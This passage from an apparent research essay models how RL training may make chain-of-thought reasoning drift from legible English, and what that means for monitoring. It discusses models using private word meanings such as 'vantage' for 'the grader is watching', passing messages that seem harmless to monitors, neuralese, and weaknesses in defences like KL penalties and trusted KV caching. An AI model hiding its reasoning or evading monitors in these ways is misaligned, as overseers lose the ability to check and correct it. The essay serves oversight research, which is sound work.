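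*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this explanation. Four models were fine-tuned on their own reasoning with such expressions suppressed, and all four got worse. The distilled R1 model's AIME score fell from 50 to 30.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the confident style works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and fails on unfamiliar ones. The change is worrying for oversight even where accuracy improves, because a remark like "This may be wrong, check the sign" is plain English and shows a monitor where the model was uncertain. Text without such remarks may be easier to follow but reveal less. The method also pulls the reasoning towards what the model would write if it already had the answer, which resembles post-hoc rationalisation. This last point is an inference, because the experiments did not test what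 a monitor could learn from the text.

More precise feedback might avoid some of this. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that criticism that follows the model's own steps concentrates the update on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. In principle, this leaves more of the ordinary wording unchanged. But any grader of steps has to read the reasoning, so its feedback also puts training pressure on how that reasoning is written. A grader that checks only the algebra probably does little harm, but one that penalizes shortcuts the model admits to would repeat the mistake of Google's small run.

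### Stronger base models

A stronger base model already solves more of the problems, so it needs fewer updates to reach a given score. Khatri and colleagues found that a much larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used. Together with the Qwen2.5 results, this is good evidence that stronger models need less RL to reach the same skill level.

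It is reasonable to infer that stronger models drift less in reaching the same level of skill. The comparison of Llama, Gemma and Qwen supports this, since Llama and Gemma became harder to follow after RL while the more capable Qwen did not. But the inference holds only if the target level of skill stays fixed. If developers give a stronger model harder tasks, it will again spend its training on problems it usually fails.

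### Starting from another model's reasoning

The largest reductions in compute come from training a student model with a teacher that has already been through RL. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a practical alternative to RL because the feedback is dense. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, one model reached 70% on AIME this way in 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL.

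The student learns the teacher's habits along with its skills, and it can pick up a style of reasoning without becoming more skilled. LMSYS (2026) showed this directly in a July 2026 experiment that set the reward for solving tasks to zero and trained a Qwen3.5 model only to match a teacher that reasoned more briefly. The student's reasoning became shorter, and its performance stayed the same.

The experiment tested brevity, which is easy to measure, but not whether the student picks up the teacher's private vocabulary as readily. It probably does, since it learns to match the teacher's probability for every token, including unusual ones. A developer could therefore choose a teacher that writes plainly, which might reduce drift more easily than any change to the RL method.

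### Spending the savings

A method that causes less drift per unit of skill can still increase total drift if developers use it to train for much more skill. If the method halves drift per unit of skill and the developer triples the gain in skill, total drift rises by half.

Past trends suggest that when algorithms become more efficient, developers build more capable models rather than make their training runs smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, while algorithms became roughly two to six times more efficient each year.

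The sigmoid curve is a further reason for concern, because gains slow near its top. With the values for the main recipe, going from 80% to 90% of the possible gain takes about 2,700 GPU-hours, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 3,800. If drift keeps pace with the amount of training, each point of skill in that last stretch comes with nearly three times as much drift. A developer that uses the compute it saves to train longer on the same problems would therefore get the least skill for the added drift. Adding new problems would avoid the flat part of the curve, but would also put new pressure on the model to change how it writes.

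*Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the same objection to research on doing without RL. If someone finds a way to reach today's capabilities with less RL, others will add the usual amount on top and get a more capable model. One contributor also says that a model trained with less RL might need to be much smarter to do equally useful work, and that much of the danger comes from how smart the model is.

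## Would drift slow down when RL compute growth slows?

Slower growth in RL compute does not guarantee slower drift, because better algorithms can keep a model improving. The outcome depends on how drift responds to extra training, which nobody has measured. Simple calculations can still show what different responses would imply, but their numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

Let E be effective RL compute, which counts efficiency gains as well as raw compute. Let D be the distance between a model's reasoning text and ordinary language, on any chosen scale. Raw RL compute initially grew about 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and can grow about 0.6 OOM a year once RL's share of training stops rising. Efficiency gains add to both figures.

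### If every tenfold increase adds the same drift

Suppose drift follows a logarithmic curve:

D = a · log₁₀ E

Here a is the drift that each tenfold increase in E adds, so drift per year equals a times the yearly growth of E in orders of magnitude (OOM). If efficiency stays constant, a fall in growth from 3 to 0.6 OOM per year slows drift fivefold.

If efficiency triples every year, it adds 0.48 OOM a year both before and after the slowdown. Growth in E falls from 3.48 to 1.08 OOM a year, and drift slows by a factor of about 3.2. The result is not very sensitive to the rate of efficiency growth. Epoch AI's range for AI training as a whole, a 2- to 50-fold efficiency gain per year, gives slowdown factors from 3.7 down to 2.0.

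McCandlish expects algorithms to start improving faster just as compute growth falls, which would make drift slow less. If efficiency gains rose from threefold to fiftyfold a year, growth in E would fall only from 3.48 to 2.3 orders of magnitude a year, and drift would slow by about a third.

Even a threefold slowdown would give researchers much more time to develop other ways of overseeing models. If a model's reasoning starts at 4 on the legibility scale from 0 to 4 and loses half a point for every tenfold increase in E, its score would fall to 2 in about 14 months at 3.48 OOM a year, but in about three years and eight months at 1.08 OOM a year.

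### If drift grows with a power of compute

Drift could instead follow a power law, D = E^b. With b = 0.5, D doubles whenever E quadruples. The table compares this with the logarithmic curve (with a = 1) over one year of thousandfold growth and three years of fourfold growth. It leaves out efficiency gains. The two measures of D use different units, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

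| | E | D if logarithmic | Added that year | D if square root | Added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| After the fast year | 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| After slow year 1 | 4,000 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 63.2 | 31.6 |
| After slow year 2 | 16,000 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 126.5 | 63.2 |
| After slow year 3 | 64,000 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 253.0 | 126.5 |

Under the square-root law, the first slow year adds slightly more drift than the fast year did, and the third adds about four times as much. Compute is growing more slowly in percentage terms, but each year still adds more compute than the year before, and the square root does not shrink those increases enough to keep yearly drift from rising.

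With a smaller exponent, b = 0.1, the first slow year adds only about 30% as much drift as the fast year. The yearly amount then grows by 15% a year and takes about nine years to return to the fast year's level. Over the period that matters for most decisions, this curve would be hard to distinguish from the logarithmic one.

The square-root relationship between drift and compute has some theoretical support. Chance drift grows with the square root of the number of updates, so its exponent with respect to compute is 0.5 if ten times more compute allows ten times more updates. If attempts lengthen during training as R1-Zero's did, ten times more updates take a hundred times more compute, and the exponent falls to 0.25. However, chance drift is probably small in large runs, and efficiency gains that let a developer use fewer updates would reduce it further.

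The pressure from a useful habit adds up faster, but it stops having an effect once nearly every attempt shows the habit. It therefore can't produce a power law that continues indefinitely.

Legibility also has a floor, because a text can't become worse than completely unreadable. Suppose a model's reasoning loses 0.1 points of legibility in the first year of slower compute growth, and that loss doubles every year afterward. It will have lost 0.7 points in total after three years and 3.1 after five. A developer who extrapolated the mild decline of the first three years in a straight line would badly underestimate the later loss.

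### If drift follows skill

A model's language may change because the model is learning new skills, regardless of how much compute the learning takes. Sullivan and Koller's small models fit this idea, since the two that had to learn the task became harder to follow and the one that could already do it did not. If drift comes from learning new skills, efficiency gains that make up for slower compute growth would also keep drift going.

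Efficiency gains would have to be very large to replace all of the lost growth in compute. On Ord's estimate, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 percentage points to a benchmark score between 20% and 80%, so growth of 3 orders of magnitude a year adds 45 points and growth of 0.6 adds 9. Better RL algorithms would have to make up the other 36 points, which would take a 250-fold efficiency gain every year. If efficiency only triples each year, the growth of skill gained through RL slows by a factor of about 3.2, the same as drift on the logarithmic curve.

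The skill assumption therefore leads to a different prediction only if skill gained outside RL also causes drift. Better pretraining is one source of such skill, but it leaves less to learn through RL. If only skill learned through RL causes drift, better pretraining could reduce it.

On the other hand, very difficult problems might require unfamiliar ideas, however a model acquired its skill. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes one form of this as "alien reasoning", in which the text uses normal words but relies on concepts that human experts can't follow, much as a layperson can't follow a proof in abstract mathematics. Schulz expects this only at very high levels of capability, where reasoning that people can understand starts to hold a model back. This kind of drift would stay near zero for a long time and then appear,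 even if compute growth had slowed years before.

### If drift follows training choices

Drift may depend mainly on what developers reward. Schulz lists pressure to shorten the chain of thought separately from the gradual drift that occurs when nothing rewards legibility. If length penalties cause most of the drift, faster or slower compute growth matters little by itself.

Scarce compute could make drift worse. Ord argues that once larger RL runs become impractical, most further gains from this kind of training will have to come from letting models write more reasoning tokens. This increases the compute needed to answer each question. Suppose a developer's capacity to serve users grows fourfold in a year, while the number of questions doubles and harder questions triple the length of the average chain of thought. Demand has then grown sixfold, so unless each token takes less compute to generate,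 the developer has to make the reasoning a third shorter.

Cutting repetition would do no harm to legibility, but further cuts would have to come from grammar, explanations or intermediate steps.

On this assumption, drift happens in jumps. The text changes when a developer introduces a penalty or new training examples, then settles once it suits the new rewards. A developer could also reverse the change while RL compute is still growing, for example by removing a length penalty. A plot of legibility against compute across several model generations might still show a smooth decline if developers happened to tighten their penalties as they scaled up.

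### Does a new base model start afresh?

These curves describe a single run that starts from ordinary language. Over several generations of models, it also matters how much each one inherits:

Dₙ = c · Dₙ₋₁ + f(Eₙ)

Dₙ is the drift of the nth model, f(Eₙ) is the drift its own RL run adds, and c is the share of the previous model's drift that the model inherits, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose RL compute stops growing altogether and each run adds one unit of drift:

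| Share inherited | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | no limit |

If drift fully resets with each generation, it stays constant when compute does. If each generation instead inherits all the earlier drift, drift keeps rising at the same pace even when compute stops growing, and the number of generations trained each year determines that pace.

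Pretraining on human text pushes c towards zero, while training on examples written by older models raises it. The odd words that persisted from o3 into later OpenAI models suggest that some drift carries over, but we can't infer how much from them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes an extreme version of carry-over. Its fictional company updates a model called Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version generated. If each update added 0.01 units of drift and removed none of the old drift, the total would reach 3.65 after a year. If each update also removed 1% of the inherited drift, the total would level off at 1. Frequent training on a model's own text is therefore much less worrying if even a small amount of fresh human text, or some other correction, reverses some of the drift each time.

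The formula is crude because it assumes that total drift is the sum of the drift from each run. If every example already uses a terse style, the next run can't make that style more common, so it may add less drift. But inheritance can also help a rare style spread when it otherwise wouldn't have, because the next run starts with more examples of it to reinforce.

Inherited drift also weakens defences that use an older model as a standard. For example, if the reference model in a KL penalty already uses words with private meanings, the penalty helps preserve those meanings.

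The same problem would affect trusted KV caching, a method that Schulz proposes. When a Transformer writes a new token, it uses keys and values, which are stored results from processing earlier tokens. In Schulz's method, a frozen copy of the model from before RL computes the keys and values, while the model in training chooses the next token. Suppose RL has taught the model in training that "vantage" means "the grader is watching". The frozen copy processes the word in its ordinary sense, so the private meaning doesn't reach later tokens and using it earns no reward. But if the frozen copy had already learned the private meaning from an older model's text, it would pass that meaning on to later tokens.

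### What the measured runs favour

Under the square-root law, about 29% of a run's drift happens in its second half, compared with about 7.5% under a logarithmic curve that covers four orders of magnitude. OpenAI found that monitorability stayed roughly flat late in two frontier runs. If drift reduces monitorability, this result fits a logarithmic law, or one in which training choices matter most, better than a steep power law.

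However, o3's changing vocabulary showed that a model's language can keep shifting while its monitorability stays flat, so the two may follow different trends.

Comparisons between developers favour training choices over RL compute as the explanation for drift. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that Claude models were notably more legible than R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, but the faulty host and Anthropic's direct training on reasoning make this weak evidence about RL compute. Stronger evidence is that models from many developers write much plainer reasoning than o3 did, even though some of them probably had more RL compute. If compute alone determined drift, at least some of these models should write stranger reasoning than o3 did.

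Compute could still have an effect within a single training recipe. If o3's writing changed because nothing rewarded a humanlike style, as a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests, more training with the same rewards might well have changed it further. How far a model's writing drifts would then depend on the amount of compute as well as on developers' choices, which would determine how quickly it drifts as compute increases.

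Nobody has fitted any of these assumptions to legibility data. Running one recipe with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, as suggested earlier for monitorability, would do much to test them. If drift grows logarithmically with compute, the two tenfold increases should add equal amounts, whereas if it grows with the square root, the second should add about three times as much as the first. If drift depends on skill, a more efficient algorithm should produce the same drift as the old one when their scores match, despite using less compute. And if changing the length penalty alters the text more than a hundredfold change in compute does, training choices matter most.

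### What forecasters expect

The most thorough published assessment is the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). *Loss of Oversight* draws on the Institute's 25 expert interviews to identify more than twenty ways oversight of AI systems could degrade. It describes the chain of thought as currently the most informative source for monitoring, but under significant pressure. It lists larger training runs as only one cause of the expected decline, along with more capable models, greater autonomy and new approaches to building AI.

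The report rates each route to degradation by likelihood and severity. Taylor explains in a LessWrong summary that "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest severity means the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

These ratings don't measure how fast anything will degrade, because their deadline is full automation, and the date of that is uncertain. Suppose a problem has a 65% chance of arriving before full automation, with the same chance each year. That yearly chance is about 41% if full automation is two years away and about 12% if it is eight years away. Rapid progress in AI could therefore bring the problem sooner even if its rating stayed the same.

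The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in a model's internal states will replace reasoning in text. If they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A slowdown in drift would not help then, because the wording of the chain of thought would hardly matter. The experts also disagreed about the extent and impact of non-human concepts, which affect whether drift could increase as models become more skilled. Finally, they disagreed about whether training a model to be honest or transparent would still work in real use. If it does, developers can offset drift more than the curves based on compute suggest.

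Taylor personally thinks the main threat to oversight is the general growth of models' capabilities, including their awareness of their situation and their ability to do work that people find hard to understand. This view is closer to the skill assumption than to one based on RL compute, although it concerns all oversight, not just language. One of the studies Taylor most wants to see would measure whether a model's internal concepts change during RL, which could help show whether words such as "watchers" are drifting along with the concepts behind them.

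In *AI 2027*, a fictional company adds neuralese to its models in March 2027. With neuralese, the network passes its internal vectors back to its earlier layers, so it can continue a long line of reasoning without turning each step into words. *AI 2027* explains the change by the amount of information passed along. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while the vectors could carry over a thousand times as much. People would probably find the vectors very hard to interpret. This would be an abrupt loss of readable reasoning rather than a gradual drift in its wording.

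The scenario also comes closest to a dated forecast based on compute. It predicts that by April 2027 the tradeoff will be much more favorable to neuralese, partly because post-training, which includes RL, will make up a larger share of training. In pretraining, an ordinary Transformer can predict every token of a known sentence at once. With neuralese, it has to go one token at a time, because each step needs the vector from the last. In RL, the model already generates its attempts token by token, so neuralese should slow training down less.

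This argument depends on how large RL's share of training is, not on how fast RL compute is growing. The share stays high after growth slows, and so does the incentive to adopt neuralese. Slower growth in RL compute could therefore reduce drift in the text without removing one of the main reasons to replace text with neuralese.

The date is much less certain than the story suggests. *AI 2027* calls its 2027 timeline roughly its creators' median guess, but considers progress up to about five times slower or faster plausible. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, though 2027 remained the single most likely year. The scenario also allows that companies might instead train models to think in efficient artificial languages, or train their English reasoning to look good until they learn to pass messages that seem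 harmless to monitors. The first AI systems to automate AI research might also still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make the story considerably more optimistic.

Public forecasters on Metaculus expected neuralese at about the same time. In *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), the median answer from 13 forecasters was June 2027. They gave a 50% chance of a release between September 2026 and September 2028, and about a 10% chance of one after the start of 2030. With so few forecasters, the median could easily shift by many months, and the question isn't about RL compute.

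Schulz set up prediction markets on several kinds of unreadable reasoning, with deadlines from January 2026 to January 2030. For the neuralese market, an architecture counts only if activations can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming tokens. GPT-6 Astra's small amount of recurrent depth would therefore count only if the number of passes had no set limit.

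The market on linguistic drift also has strict criteria for resolving "yes". A leading model has to develop a language that people can't read, beyond common abbreviations and switches between languages. The behaviour must arise without researchers training it for a demonstration, occur in a significant share of cases or in specific domains, and help the model perform better. The market could resolve "no" at every deadline while legibility fell from 4 to 2, because a text that readers can partly follow isn't a new language. Even a market price near 0% or 100% would therefore be weak evidence about the gradual decline that the curves describe.

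Korbak and colleagues still provide the most direct statement about compute, warning that scaling up RL could erode legible reasoning. They cite earlier experiments in which language models fine-tuned with RL drifted away from legible English. Their warning indicates the direction of the effect, but not its rate or timing. It is compatible with both the logarithmic curve, on which drift slows along with compute growth, and the square-root curve, on which it does not.
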